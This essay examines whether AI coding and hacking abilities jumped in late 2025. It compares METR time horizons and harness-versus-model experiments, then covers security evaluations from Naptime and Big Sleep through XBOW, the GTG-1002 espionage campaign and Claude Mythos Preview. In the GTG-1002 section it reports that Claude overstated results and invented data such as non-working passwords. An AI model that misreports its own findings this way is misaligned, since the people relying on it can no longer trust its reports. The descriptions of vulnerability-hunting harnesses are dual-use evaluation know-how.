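If a new model had carried agents across a line in November, it ought to stand out from the models before it. METR's time horizons are a good place to look, because METR tested several of 2025's models on the same tasks. In January 2026 METR enlarged its set from 170 to 228 tasks and produced new estimates for some models. These are the 50% horizons in minutes, with confidence intervals in brackets:

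| Model | Released in 2025 | Older task set | Newer task set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | May | 86 [44–144] | 101 [58–170] |
| GPT-5 | August | 138 [68–281] | 214 [117–480] |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September | 122 [59–252] | no estimate |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | November | 173 [81–411] | no estimate |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November | 289 [110–1,268] | 320 [170–729] |

On the newer tasks, Opus 4.5's horizon is 1.5 times GPT-5's, and the intervals overlap heavily. METR estimates that horizons have doubled every 131 days since 2023. Opus 4.5 came out 109 days after GPT-5, so steady growth from GPT-5 predicts

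214 × 2^(109/131) ≈ 381 minutes

Opus 4.5's time horizon of 320 minutes is a little below that prediction. Extrapolating from GPT-5 with METR's 89-day doubling time since 2024 gives about 500 minutes, and using the 196-day doubling time for the whole period since 2019 gives about 315. These predictions would be too high if GPT-5's estimate was too high by chance, but there is no sign of a leap.

In December 2025, when METR had only the older tasks, its chart gave some support to the impression of a jump. Opus 4.5's time horizon was 289 minutes, more than twice GPT-5's 138, while the trend on those tasks predicted about 218. The newer tasks raised GPT-5's estimate by 55% and Opus 4.5's by only 11%, which removed most of the apparent jump.

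Even the newer figures are rough. METR has timed people on only five of its 31 tasks that take eight hours or more, and has estimated the times for the rest. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, staff choose a harness for each model after trying it on a small set of development tasks. This brings each estimate closer to the model's best performance, but the trend then includes some progress in harnesses. METR also corrected a statistical mistake in March 2026, so its current values differ somewhat from those in the table.

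Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score, shows no jump either. Scores from late 2025 are on the index's trend, and Opus 4.5 didn't set a record.

Coding benchmarks are harder to interpret. In November, Willison collected SWE-bench Verified scores of 77.9% for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, 77.2% for Sonnet 4.5 and 76.2% for Google's Gemini 3 Pro. But the highest fair score on that benchmark is about 84%, so it couldn't have shown a large jump. Terminal-Bench 2.0 had more room for improvement, and OpenAI reported scores of 58.1% for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, 54.2% for Gemini 3 Pro and 42.8% for Sonnet 4.5.

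CORE-Bench is the best evidence for Fowler's view. Opus 4.5 did no better than its predecessor in the benchmark's own harness but much better in Claude Code. A trend measured in other harnesses could miss such a gain, although METR found that Opus 4.5 did about equally well in Claude Code and in a plain loop.

The frontier's trend also differs somewhat from what any one person experienced. A programmer who used only Anthropic's models would have gone from Sonnet 4.5 to Opus 4.5 in two months. On the older tasks, the horizon rose from 122 to 289 minutes, a factor of 2.4. When METR reran both models on those tasks with new testing software, the horizon rose from 164 to 270 minutes, a factor of 1.6. The usual trend would lengthen the horizon by about a third in two months. The intervals are so wide that the difference could be due to chance, but Claude users may really have seen a larger improvement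 than the field as a whole.

Willison (2025), one of the people behind the claim, happened to try the reverse swap. *Claude Opus 4.5, and why evaluating new LLMs is increasingly difficult*, his review on the day of the model's release, describes a weekend with a preview of Opus 4.5 in Claude Code. The model did most of the work on a new version of one of his software tools, in 20 commits that touched 39 files. When the preview expired on Sunday evening with some issues still open, he went back to Sonnet 4.5 and kept working at the same pace.

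He concluded only that his work hadn't shown a difference between the models, not that they were equal. This is one person's impression, and the issues left for Sunday night may have been easy. Still, he compared the two models in the same harness on the same project, within hours of each other, and noticed no difference. He spoke of an inflection point six weeks later.

Others felt a large difference. Max Woolf, a self-described sceptic whom Willison quotes, wrote that Opus 4.5 and its successors were an order of magnitude better than coding models from months earlier. He had given them increasingly ambitious projects, where a difference would show if the improvement was in handling longer tasks.

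### How a steady gain can feel sudden

Suppose a task takes 100 steps and the agent has the same chance of getting through each one without a fatal mistake. If that chance is 98%, the agent finishes the task 13% of the time, because 0.98^100 ≈ 0.13. At 99%, it finishes 37% of the time, nearly three times as often.

The effect depends on the length of the task:

| Reliability per step | 30 steps | 100 steps | 300 steps |
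|---|---|---|---|
| 96% | 29% | 2% | under 0.1% |
| 98% | 55% | 13% | 0.2% |
| 99% | 74% | 37% | 5% |
| 99.5% | 86% | 61% | 22% |

With each row, the error rate halves and the length of task that the agent finishes half the time doubles, from 17 steps to 34, 69 and 138. A time horizon that doubles at regular intervals therefore goes with an error rate that halves at regular intervals. Both changes look gradual, but someone who keeps trying tasks of one length will see a jump in the share that the agent finishes.

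People's decisions about whether to use an agent can make the change even sharper. If a job takes an hour by hand, a programmer might need 15 minutes to explain it to an agent and check the result, and would still have to do the job if the agent failed. Delegating would then take 67 minutes on average at a 13% success rate, which is slower than working by hand, and 53 minutes at 37%, which is faster. Someone who tried agents in the summer and again at Christmas could fairly report that the agents hadn't worked before and now did.

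This also suggests why the dates differ. A programmer with 30-step tasks would have found agents useful well before one with 300-step tasks, and Cherny's small codebases would put him among the early ones. But if everyone's tasks are different, the number of people who find agents useful should rise smoothly. The arithmetic therefore explains why a change can feel sudden to one person, but not why so many people felt it in the same few weeks.

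The step from GPT-5 to Opus 4.5 was also smaller than the step from 98% to 99%. If the chance of failure per minute is constant, METR's time horizons imply that GPT-5 would finish a four-hour task 46% of the time and Opus 4.5 would finish it 59% of the time. For a user who moved from Sonnet 4.5 to Opus 4.5, the figures from METR's new testing software imply a rise from 36% to 54%. Either increase could make it worthwhile to give such a task to an agent, but only for people for whom it was already nearly worthwhile.

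Real failures aren't this evenly spread. METR reports that, among tasks that take a person 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The formula suits the mixed third best. An agent that always fails a task probably lacks a particular skill or piece of information, and a slightly lower error rate won't help much.

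The calculation also doesn't show whether an improvement came from the model or the harness. A mistake is fatal only if the agent never fixes it, so a harness that catches half of the mistakes that would otherwise be fatal raises the success rate per step from 98% to 99% with the same model weights. SWE-agent's syntax check worked in roughly this way in 2024. Finding out whether the model or the harness improved in late 2025 requires a test that holds one of them fixed.

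### Old and new releases of a harness

Users have difficulty doing this because their harness changes without their noticing. *Don't Blame the Large Language Model* (Ben Sghaier, Li and colleagues, 2026) counted the releases of five open-source coding harnesses. Codex averaged 12.4 releases a week and had 87 in December 2025. Most coding harnesses update themselves or press the user to update. Users usually blame the model when an agent gets worse after an update, and they may be as likely to credit the model when the agent improves.

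Liu and Han tested whether agents needed a newer harness. They ran Claude Opus 5, a model from 2026, in Claude Code 1.0.100, which Anthropic released on 1 September 2025, nearly three months before Opus 4.5. The agent passed 34 of the 45 hardest tasks from SWE-bench Verified. In three runs with a Claude Code release from a year later, it passed 36, 35 and 35.

The old release also had a handicap, because it didn't switch on extended reasoning by default. Opus 5 wrote no private reasoning in that run, and each attempt cost $0.73 on average, compared with $1.51 to $1.83 in the newer release. A harness from before November was evidently good enough for a strong model on this kind of work. If agents had needed Claude Code's improvements from that autumn in order to work, Opus 5 should have done much worse without them.

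The task set is too small to reveal a moderate difference. In Liu and Han's first round of runs, no model solved eight of the 45 tasks in any harness, so Opus 5 was already near the highest score achievable in practice. A model from mid-2026 may also cope with harness faults that would have hindered one from 2025. Fixing a single bug also doesn't test whatever Anthropic changed to help with sessions that last for hours.

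Ben Sghaier and colleagues ran the opposite experiment, keeping the model fixed and changing the harness. They tested 35 successive releases of Qwen Code, a harness that Alibaba launched in August 2025. The releases run up to early 2026, so they span the months in dispute. Each release ran the same open model, Qwen3-Next-80B, twice on each of 50 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, for 3,500 runs in all.

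The pass rate averaged 30.5% and ranged from 23% to 39%, with no significant trend across releases (rank correlation 0.21, p = 0.231). The highest rate came from some of the earliest releases. The first nine releases of the harness used about 391,000 tokens per task, and the latest used about 668,000. The text sent at the start of a task had grown by 8%, and the agent took 18% more turns, each of which sent the whole history again.

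Token use rose by 52% between two releases a day apart, while the pass rate stayed at 26%. Ben Sghaier and colleagues attribute the rise to a rewrite of the search tools and a new format for tool output. In a later release, token use more than doubled while the pass rate rose from 26% to 33%. All of these changes had passed the project's automated checks, which didn't measure how well the agent worked or how many tokens it used.

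The paper argues that the changes in pass rate come from the releases rather than chance, because the first and second runs had similar overall results. That claim is too strong. The two runs disagreed on 12.3% of tasks, so by the earlier formula for rerun noise, the difference between two runs of 50 tasks has a standard deviation of 5 points, and their average has a standard deviation of about 2.5. With that much noise, 35 identical releases would spread over about 10 points by chance, well over half of the observed 16-point range. The gap between the 26% and the 33% may therefore not be real, and the best and worst scores may partly reflect luck. The lack of an upward trend is more reliable evidence because it uses all 35 releases.

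The study could have missed a gain in two ways. It stopped every attempt after ten minutes, which would hurt later releases if their extra turns needed more time. The model it used for every release is also fairly weak, and on CORE-Bench the newest model gained most from a better harness. A newer model might likewise have gained more from Qwen Code's later releases.

### The runs that are missing

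Liu and Han compared an old and a new harness using a new model, and Ben Sghaier and colleagues did the same with an older model. Neither study found that the newer harness raised the pass rate. Both results favour the view that the models, rather than the harnesses, explain the improvement, but they come from different products and model families, and from tasks much shorter than those that impressed people in November.

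Nobody seems to have published a test of the models from just before November in the harnesses from just after it. Such a test would run both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5 in the versions of Claude Code from September 2025, late November 2025 and February 2026. The tasks would take a person several hours, every run would have the same budget, and repeated runs would show how much scores vary by chance. A similar test could run GPT-5 and its successors in the Codex releases from those dates.

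If Sonnet 4.5 performed as well in the February harness release as Opus 4.5 did in the November one, the models were ready by September, before the harness was. The latent date would then be two months earlier, and Willison's Sunday evening would be less surprising. If Sonnet 4.5 performed equally badly in all three releases while Opus 4.5 performed well in all three, Karpathy would be right to credit the models. If only Opus 4.5 improved with the later releases, Fowler's account would be the best of the three.

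The closest result is from early 2026, when METR ran GPT-5 in Codex and found no improvement over its own harness. This is weak evidence against the idea that older models were held back by their software. But METR tested only one product on its own tasks and didn't compare successive releases.

GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, one of November's main releases, would be hard to fit into such a grid. OpenAI trained it to work across several context windows by compaction, which is usually the harness's job, and at first offered it only inside Codex, so outsiders couldn't run the model without that harness. Willison pointed out that Claude Code already compacted its history and that people were unsure what was new.

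The experiment also gets harder with time. Old releases of a harness usually remain available to download, but outsiders can't run a closed model once its developer stops serving it. When METR moved to its newer tasks, it couldn't re-estimate some older models because their developers had withdrawn them.

### Price, holidays and practice

Something has to explain why so many people noticed at once, and there are several candidates besides a jump in ability.

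Price is one explanation that is easy to overlook. Anthropic charged $5 per million input tokens and $25 per million output tokens for Opus 4.5, down from $15 and $75 for the previous Opus. Sonnet 4.5 cost $3 and $15, so Opus went from five times the price of Sonnet to less than twice. Many people who had been using Sonnet to save money could now afford Opus. They would have noticed a large improvement even though the frontier had moved at its usual pace, partly because the lower price let them switch to a larger model.

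Fowler suggests the timing came from the Christmas break, which gave people with busy jobs a couple of weeks to try the new models. This would explain Karpathy's date of December better than a release on 24 November does. It also fits the public GitHub activity of Tobias Lütke, Shopify's chief executive, which is sparse for most of 2025 and then picks up sharply in December, January and February. People who tried agents over the break could have noticed months of gradual improvement all at once. Anyone who had last tried one in the spring would have been comparing Opus 4.5 with models whose horizons were at most a third as long.

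Publicity probably helped as well. Willison was already calling Woolf's essay another in the genre of posts about November, and the writer Paul Ford told the same story in the *New York Times*. Such accounts lead some people to try the agents and have the experience they read about. They also give people a common date for something that may have happened to them at different times. The inconsistent release dates given for GPT-5.2 show how easily details passed from one account to the next.

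Users also learned how to work with agents. Lütke had an agent run about 120 experiments on an old piece of Shopify's software, and it cut the time for one operation by about half. Willison thinks this was possible only because the project had 974 tests for the agent to check its work against. *Agentic Much?* (Robbes, Matricon and colleagues, 2026) cites a study in which developers who split their work into smaller tasks succeeded more often than those who handed over the whole thing. Many projects also contain files of instructions for agents, which harnesses load at the start of each session. A team that has spent six months writing tests and instructions will get more out of any model, and may credit the improvement to the model it happens to be using.

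Opus 4.5 was still better than earlier models, by about as much as the trend would suggest. The other causes help explain why an improvement of ordinary size had such an unusual reception.

### What developers did

If coding agents suddenly became more useful in November 2025, there should be some trace of it in what people did. Robbes and colleagues looked for signs of coding agents in 128,018 GitHub projects, such as instruction files and commits that name an agent as co-author. They estimated that 22% to 29% of the projects had adopted an agent by 21 February 2026. Larger and more mature projects had done so at about the same rate as smaller ones.

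They date the rapid growth from March 2025, the month after Claude Code's public release and eight months before the supposed turning point in November. This fits Cherny's account of growth through the year better than Karpathy's claim that agents basically didn't work until December. But the estimate counts a project as an adopter if it has any trace of an agent. A team that let an agent fix one typo in June and write most of its code in January would count only as an adopter from June, so the estimate could miss a rise in how much work people gave to agents. Users can also switch the traces off.

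The blogger Anand tested the narrower claim that former programmers were rushing back to coding after November. In a sample of about 1,700 developers on GitHub, he found ten dormant developers who had returned, and most of those who had been less active in the past year stayed that way. Lütke's burst of commits seems to be real, but such bursts seem to be rare. The sample is weaker evidence about people who were programming all along and changed how they worked.

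METR's trials measured speed directly by having experienced developers do some tasks with AI tools and others without. In early 2025, tasks took 19% longer with AI, and the developers overestimated how much it helped them. Their misjudgment should lower confidence in testimony about when agents began to work, including the testimony behind the November claim.

In the follow-up, METR (2026) estimated that AI cut task time by 18% for developers returning from the first trial (with an interval from 38% less to 9% more) and by 4% for newly recruited developers (15% less to 9% more). According to Dubach's *93% of developers use AI coding tools. Productivity hasn't moved*, the first trial's interval ran from 2% to 39% more time, which barely overlaps with the interval for returning developers. Something probably improved during 2025, but the two trials can't date the improvement to November, because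 Opus 4, GPT-5, Sonnet 4.5 and many harness releases came out between them.

The true speedup may be larger, because the trial was losing the developers and tasks that stood to benefit most from AI. Dubach reports that developers increasingly declined to take part, and that 30–50% of participants held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. METR therefore treats its data as very weak evidence for the size of the change. Birchtree's *An update from the study that said devs were actually slower* quotes METR's conclusion that AI was probably speeding developers up more in early 2026 than a year earlier.

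METR is now redesigning the experiment. The refusals that spoiled it are also evidence of adoption, perhaps better evidence than the 18%, because these developers turned down paid work to avoid coding by hand.

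## Security agents of 2024 and 2025: the same models with better tools

The argument over November 2025 lacked a test of an existing model in a better harness, but cybersecurity researchers were already familiar with that kind of experiment. Developers test whether their models could help attackers, and a poor harness can make a capable model look harmless. In 2024, two groups of researchers gave models better tools and reran published hacking tests on which the models had done badly.

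### Meta's test and Project Naptime

Meta's *CyberSecEval 2* (Bhatt, Chennabasappa and colleagues, 2024), the first of these tests, gave models short programs that each contained a security flaw. Software generated most of the programs at random, so a model couldn't have memorised the answers. In the buffer overflow tests, the model had to find an input that overwrote a value in the program's memory. It earned half marks for changing the value at all and full marks for changing it to the right one. In the memory corruption tests, it had to make the program crash.

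Most models scored zero on the buffer overflow tests. Bhatt and colleagues concluded that language models had "a ways to go" and in their present state were unlikely to disrupt attack or defence.

Sergei Glazunov and Mark Brand of Google Project Zero, a team that looks for unknown flaws in widely used software, thought the test was unrealistically hard. The model received the whole program and had to give a single answer in a fixed format, with no room for reasoning. A human researcher would test a guess, see what happened and try again.

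Project Naptime, the harness that Glazunov and Brand (2024) described in June, lets a model work that way. It provides a code browser, a Python interpreter for calculations, and a debugger that shows what the program does with a given input. When the model reports success, the harness checks whether the input works. Each attempt can last up to 16 steps.

Glazunov and Brand also reran Meta's original prompt. For the memory corruption tests, they added a tool that detects memory errors reliably, because some crashes had been hard to reproduce. These are the scores for GPT-4 Turbo, on a scale from 0 to 1:

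| | Buffer overflow, one attempt | Buffer overflow, 20 attempts | Memory corruption, one attempt | Memory corruption, 20 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta's published score | 0.05 | – | 0.16 | – |
| Meta's prompt, rerun | 0.02 | 0.20 | 0.16 | – |
| Meta's prompt with error detector | – | – | 0.32 | 0.42 |
| Naptime | 0.71 | 1.00 | 0.36 | 0.76 |

In its announcement, Google claimed an improvement of up to 20 times, from a score of 0.05 to 1.00. The lower score came from a single attempt and the higher one from ten or more, but the gain on buffer overflows is very large even when both scores come from a single attempt. With Meta's prompt, every success in the reruns earned only half marks.

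For memory corruption, the announcement gives a rise from 0.24 to 0.76, but GPT-4 Turbo's published score was 0.16, so the 0.24 apparently belongs to another model. Of the 60 points between 0.16 and 0.76, the error detector accounts for 16, twenty attempts with Meta's prompt add another 10, and Naptime adds the last 34. With one attempt, Naptime adds only 4 points to GPT-4 Turbo's score and slightly lowers Gemini 1.5 Pro's.

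Naptime's advantage therefore depends heavily on the number of attempts. Glazunov and Brand had hoped that a model would explore several ideas in one run, but they found this very inefficient and had it start over instead. Counting the best of 20 attempts is reasonable here because a user needs only one working input, and the harness can check each answer automatically, so the user never has to read the failures.

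Some of the generated programs also had an unintended, much easier solution. After Glazunov and Brand removed it, GPT-4 Turbo scored 0.32 with Meta's prompt and the error detector and 0.55 with Naptime, both over 20 attempts. The gain from the harness was then 23 points instead of 34.

A weaker model got much less out of the same tools. On buffer overflows, with 20 attempts:

| | Meta's prompt | Naptime |
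|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.19 | 0.21 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.20 | 1.00 |

The better model alone adds 1 point, the better harness alone adds 2, and the two together add 81, so nearly all of the gain depends on having both. Glazunov and Brand explain that smaller models struggle to chain several tool calls without a mistake. But part of this dependence came from the wording of the task, which didn't mention that the program had a flaw to exploit. Adding one sentence about the flaw raised the score of another small model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, from 0.26 to as much as 0.72. Glazunov and Brand expected GPT-3.5 Turbo to improve as well.

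GPT-4 Turbo had the skill before it was tested with Naptime. Rerunning Meta's prompt gave about the same low scores as Meta's tests, so the model hadn't improved in the meantime. The latent date for these puzzles is therefore no later than April 2024, when Meta published its results.

This doesn't show that Meta was wrong about attack and defence. Glazunov and Brand themselves thought such tools needed to improve substantially before they could affect a security researcher's daily work. Every test program has a flaw that the model can reach through the program's input, whereas much of real research is finding the right place to look.

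### Big Sleep's first real flaw

Naptime grew into Big Sleep, a collaboration with Google DeepMind, and the team tried it on SQLite, a widely used database program. In early October 2024 the team reported a memory error to SQLite's developers, who fixed it the same day, before it appeared in an official release. Google Project Zero (2024) believed this was the first public example of an AI agent finding an unknown and exploitable memory-safety flaw in widely used software. ITPro reported Google's clarification that AI tools had already found other kinds of flaw, so the claim is narrower than some headlines suggested.

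The agent ran on Gemini 1.5 Pro, and the team helped it decide where to look. They chose SQLite because another group's system had recently found a less serious bug there. They collected recent changes to its code, discarded the trivial ones by hand, and gave the agent one change at a time to search for related problems that the developers might have missed. Google Project Zero considered this a better fit for the models of the time than an open-ended search because it removes much of the ambiguity.

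The model's contribution was still considerable. The flaw was only loosely related to the change the agent started from. When its first test failed because a component was missing, the agent found a substitute. It also used knowledge of SQLite that the human researchers lacked. But it was vague about what it was looking for, and gave a clear explanation only after the program crashed. The team had supplied a version of SQLite with extra internal checks, and one of these caught the error, so the harness gave the agent the clear signal it needed.

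Automated testing had missed the flaw. The usual method, fuzzing, feeds a program huge numbers of varied inputs. SQLite's regular fuzzing set-ups mostly didn't include the affected code, and 150 processor-hours of fuzzing with a suitable set-up didn't find the flaw either. Even so, the Big Sleep team thought a fuzzer built for a specific target would probably be at least as effective as their agent.

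It is harder to say whether Gemini 1.5 Pro had this skill all along. Naptime's June results already included a model of that name, so the latent date may be several months before October. But Google Project Zero describes one successful run and gives no success rate, and nobody tested the same model on SQLite without the tools or without the starting points. The dispute over how much such guidance contributes grew much bigger in 2026, with Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview.

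### A plain harness on a high-school benchmark

In December 2024, Palisade Research, a group that studies dangerous AI capabilities, repeated Project Zero's exercise on another benchmark, InterCode-CTF. It has 100 "capture the flag" puzzles from a practice site for high-school students. In each puzzle, the agent has to solve a security problem to find a hidden piece of text, the flag.

In earlier tests, GPT-4 solved 40 of the 100 tasks in the benchmark's original paper, Google DeepMind reported 24 of 81 for Gemini 1.0, and a more elaborate harness called EnIGMA reached 72 of 100. *Hacking CTFs with Plain Agents* (Turtayev, Petrov and colleagues, 2024) reports solving 81 of 85, or 95%, with what it describes as well-known and simple methods.

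Turtayev and colleagues started from the benchmark's own harness, which limited the agent to ten actions per task, its five most recent steps, and at most 500 characters of each result. The agent often found a flag but ran out of turns before submitting it. The researchers gave it the full history, longer results, more turns and a set of common security tools. They also used ReAct, in which the model writes down its reasoning before each action, and added a planning step.

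The jump from DeepMind's 29% to 95% mixes a change of model with a change of harness. Turtayev and colleagues' results for GPT-4o make a better comparison:

| Harness | Attempts allowed | Tasks solved, of 85 |
|---|---|---|
| Original design | 1 | 26 |
| Original design | 10 | 43 |
| ReAct | 5 | 78 |
| ReAct with a plan by GPT-4o | 5 | 79 |
| ReAct with a plan by o1-preview | 5 | 81 |

With the improved harness, the same model solved 36 more tasks in half as many attempts. Using a stronger model, o1-preview, for planning added only two more. When Turtayev and colleagues replaced GPT-4o with the smaller GPT-4o-mini for everything except planning, the agent still solved 71 tasks, compared with 53 for the full-size GPT-4 in the original design with ten attempts.

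No single feature accounts for the improvement. The agent solved eight fewer tasks without the structured format for the model's replies, four fewer with ten turns instead of 30, three fewer without the planning step, and three fewer without the extra software. These losses are small because five attempts and the remaining features often make up for what was removed.

The lead over EnIGMA is smaller than the gap between 95% and 72%. Turtayev and colleagues left out 15 tasks that they considered unsolvable in their set-up, mostly because the tasks needed websites that no longer existed. If EnIGMA failed all 15, it solved 72 of the remaining 85, or about 85%. The tasks had also been public since 2023, so the models may have seen some answers in training. When asked to submit flags without working on the tasks, the agent got nine right, although seven of these tasks may be easy. In another case,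 it went to a web address that belonged to a different task. But memorised answers would help GPT-4o in both harnesses, so they probably explain little of the gain from 43 to 79.

The GPT-4o version in these experiments dates from 6 August 2024. If the milestone is 90% on this benchmark in up to five attempts, its latent date is therefore no later than that, four months before Palisade's paper. One objection is that the first section's rule excludes harnesses whose builders worked from the test tasks, and Turtayev and colleagues improved theirs by reading the agent's logs on these same puzzles and installing software that the model had tried to use. But without the added software the agent solved only three fewer tasks, and the other changes would be sensible on almost any benchmark, so the model probably already had the skill and the tuning inflated its score a little.

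### What the earlier verdicts got wrong

Meta's test and the early InterCode results gave only lower bounds on what the models could do, but people read them as evidence of the models' limits. Turtayev and colleagues say their result contradicts earlier research suggesting that leading models can't do cybersecurity.

The corrected results show that the earlier tests underestimated how well models could solve small puzzles, in some cases by more than half the scoring scale. Because the results still cover only such puzzles, they aren't evidence that the models of 2024 could break into a defended network.

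This matters most when a developer uses a test to judge whether a model is safe to release. The harness should then be at least as good as one a determined outsider could build soon afterwards. Palisade's changes were mostly ordinary prompting and tool use, so an outsider could easily have made them. Both groups of researchers called for stronger tests, and Turtayev and colleagues expected future tests to need harder problems because this benchmark had almost no unsolved problems left.

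### GPT-5 in XBOW's platform

By August 2025, developers were testing models under more generous conditions. For its *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), OpenAI ran its models on more than 100 capture-the-flag challenges at high-school, university and professional level. Each model had a Linux machine with common security tools, and OpenAI estimated the chance that at least one of 12 attempts would succeed. GPT-5 did about as well as its predecessor, o3. Without hints, it solved none of OpenAI's simulated network attacks. OpenAI warned that a better harness could raise the results substantially.

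A week later, XBOW published a very different report. The company sells an automated platform for penetration testing, which means attacking a system with its owner's permission to find its weaknesses. De Moor and Ziegler (2025) wrote in *XBOW Unleashes GPT-5’s Hidden Hacking Power, Doubling Performance* that the platform had brought out abilities that OpenAI's tests missed. On XBOW's internal benchmark, the pass rate rose from 55% to 79% when GPT-5 replaced a combination of Claude Sonnet and Gemini.

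XBOW had also demonstrated its agent on live systems at a security conference. When it repeated the run the following week with GPT-5, the agent broke into nearly twice as many targets in the same time. In another comparison, the GPT-5 agent found 70% of the old agent's vulnerabilities in a single run, while the old agent found 23% of the GPT-5 agent's. With GPT-5, the median number of steps needed to build a working attack fell from 24 to 17.

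De Moor and Ziegler kept the platform fixed and changed the model. By the tests in the first section, their 24-point gain is evidence about GPT-5, or about how well GPT-5 suits the platform, though their headline credits the platform. They don't report GPT-5's score on the same tasks in a simpler harness, so their result can't show how much the platform adds.

Nor does the result contradict OpenAI's directly, because the two companies compared GPT-5 with different models on different tasks:

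| | OpenAI's harness and tasks | XBOW's platform and tasks |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | About equal to GPT-5 | No figure given |
| Claude Sonnet and Gemini combined | Not tested | 55% |
| GPT-5 | About equal to o3 | 79% |

To show that its platform helped GPT-5 more than o3, XBOW would need to report o3's score and run both models on its own tasks in a plain harness. De Moor and Ziegler do say they "didn't get much joy out of o3", which suggests that GPT-5's lead over o3 was larger in their platform than in OpenAI's tests.

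The way OpenAI counted successes may explain some of this difference. If a model's chance of solving a challenge rises from 30% to 60% per attempt, its chance of at least one success in 12 independent attempts rises only from 98.6% to nearly 100%. XBOW reported that GPT-5 found vulnerabilities more consistently than earlier models, and a measure that allows 12 attempts mostly hides that kind of improvement.

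OpenAI's own document also contains evidence, gathered without XBOW's platform, that GPT-5 was better than o3. Pattern Labs, an outside evaluator, found that GPT-5 solved several challenges that o3 couldn't and did better on those that both could solve. It solved 17 of 18 easy challenges, 8 of 14 medium ones and none of the four hard ones. Pattern Labs nevertheless concluded that GPT-5 would give only limited help to a moderately skilled attacker.

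De Moor and Ziegler attribute the gain partly to GPT-5's ability to write long, correct sequences of commands that explore a system and act on what they find. Earlier reasoning models tended to theorise too much before looking at the system. GPT-5's strength plausibly matters more in a harness that lets the model explore, but XBOW didn't test this explanation for the gain separately.

The size of the gain also depends on which model GPT-5 is compared with. In XBOW's chart of pass rates, as Kellogg (2025) describes it, Claude Opus 4.1 scored just under 60%, so GPT-5's lead over it is closer to 20 points than 24. According to a note on the chart, GPT-5 ran at high reasoning effort, but de Moor and Ziegler don't give the earlier models' effort settings or the cost of the runs. XBOW's benchmark is private, so outsiders can't check the result, and the company benefits if customers believe that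 a model needs its platform.

XBOW published its account eight days after OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August, so whatever skill XBOW measured was already present at release. There was almost no delay between the latent date and the demonstration because XBOW's platform already existed. If OpenAI underestimated the model, outsiders noticed within days.

### GTG-1002

Earlier evidence had come from benchmarks and authorised tests. In November 2025, Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* described a real operation detected by the company in mid-September. It attributed the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group, which it called GTG-1002. The group had used Claude Code against about 30 organisations. *Autonomous AI Cyberattack*, from heise online, repeats Anthropic's estimate that Claude Code did 80 to 90% of the work.

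Anthropic credited both the model and the software around it. It had recently argued that models had become useful for cyber operations, citing tests in which their abilities doubled in six months, and it presented the campaign as a sign of how quickly attackers were using those abilities at scale. But the attackers had also built a framework that used Claude to coordinate the operation, which largely removed the need for people to direct each stage.

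But Claude often overstated its findings and sometimes invented data, according to passages from Anthropic reproduced in Ars Technica's *Researchers question Anthropic claim that AI-assisted attack was 90% autonomous* (2025). It reported obtaining passwords that didn't work, or presented public information as a discovery. The attackers had to check every claimed result. Naptime avoided this problem in 2024 because its harness could automatically test whether an input worked, but much of an espionage campaign can't be checked so simply.

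BleepingComputer's *Anthropic claims of Claude AI-automated cyberattacks met with doubt* (2025) reports that some researchers called Anthropic's account of the attacks "made up" and others accused the company of overstating it. CyberScoop quotes the security researcher Kevin Beaumont, who complained that the techniques were all off the shelf and that Anthropic had given outsiders little means of verifying its claims.

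Anthropic published no indicators of compromise, the technical traces that let other organisations check whether the same attackers have targeted them. The University of Melbourne's *An AI lab says Chinese-backed bots are running cyber espionage attacks* contrasts this with US government warnings about Chinese espionage, which include detailed indicators. It also calls Anthropic's claims unsurprising and the campaign's success limited.

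These objections concern different claims. The missing indicators make it hard to confirm what happened. The familiar techniques are a reason to doubt that the model had any new hacking skill, but they don't rule out that it had become good enough to carry out familiar steps with less supervision. Limited success is consistent with either view.

Even if the figure of 80 to 90% is accurate, it measures only the share of the work the model did. Ordinary attack software can also perform most of the actions in an operation without deserving most of the credit for planning it. Finding out what the model contributed would require running the attackers' framework with an older model, and the same Claude model in a plain harness, against a simulated network, but nobody has published either test.

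The campaign therefore gives only a loose bound on the latent date. If Anthropic's account is right, a Claude model available by mid-September 2025 could do this work with that framework and some human direction. An earlier model might have managed it too, but the attackers had no reason to show outsiders whether one could.

A later threat report from Anthropic (September 2026) suggests the arrangement became common. In most of the operations it describes, AI carried out or coordinated parts of the attack, often through frameworks that ran several agents, while people still chose the targets and reviewed the stolen data.

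## Claude Mythos Preview and the dispute over who found the vulnerabilities

In 2024 Big Sleep's researchers chose the program their agent searched and the code changes it started from. On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which the company said needed much less guidance. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) reported in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* that the model could find unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser, and then write working attacks on them. Anthropic withheld the model from general release but gave selected companies and open-source developers access through a programme called Project Glasswing, so that they could fix their software first.

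Within two days the security company AISLE replied that small, freely available models could spot some of the same flaws. Much of the argument that followed was confused because the two companies had tested different parts of the work.

### Anthropic's evidence

The oldest flaw that Carlini and colleagues described had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years. Another had been in FreeBSD for 17 years, and the model found and exploited it with no human help after the first request. The researchers said they had thousands more that looked serious. Over 99% of the flaws were still unpatched, so they withheld the details and published cryptographic fingerprints of some reports, which will let outsiders check later that the reports existed in April.

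The harness was simple, and Anthropic had used it with earlier models. It put a program and its source code on an isolated machine and started Claude Code with a prompt that amounted to a request to find a security flaw. The model first rated each file from 1 to 5 for how likely it was to contain a flaw. Separate runs then took one file each, starting with the highest rated. In each run the model read the code, guessed where a flaw might be, ran the program to check, and wrote a report with a demonstration. A final run of the same model judged whether each report was real and important. A thousand runs on OpenBSD cost less than $20,000 in total and produced several dozen other findings.

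Carlini and colleagues also compared Mythos Preview with Claude Opus 4.6, released in February, in two tests. In the first, the models tried to turn known Firefox flaws into working exploits. In the second, they tried to crash about a thousand open-source projects through roughly 7,000 entry points, with each crash graded from 1 (a basic crash) to 5 (full control of the program).

| | Opus 4.6 | Mythos Preview |
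|---|---|---|
| Working Firefox exploits | 2, in several hundred attempts | 181 |
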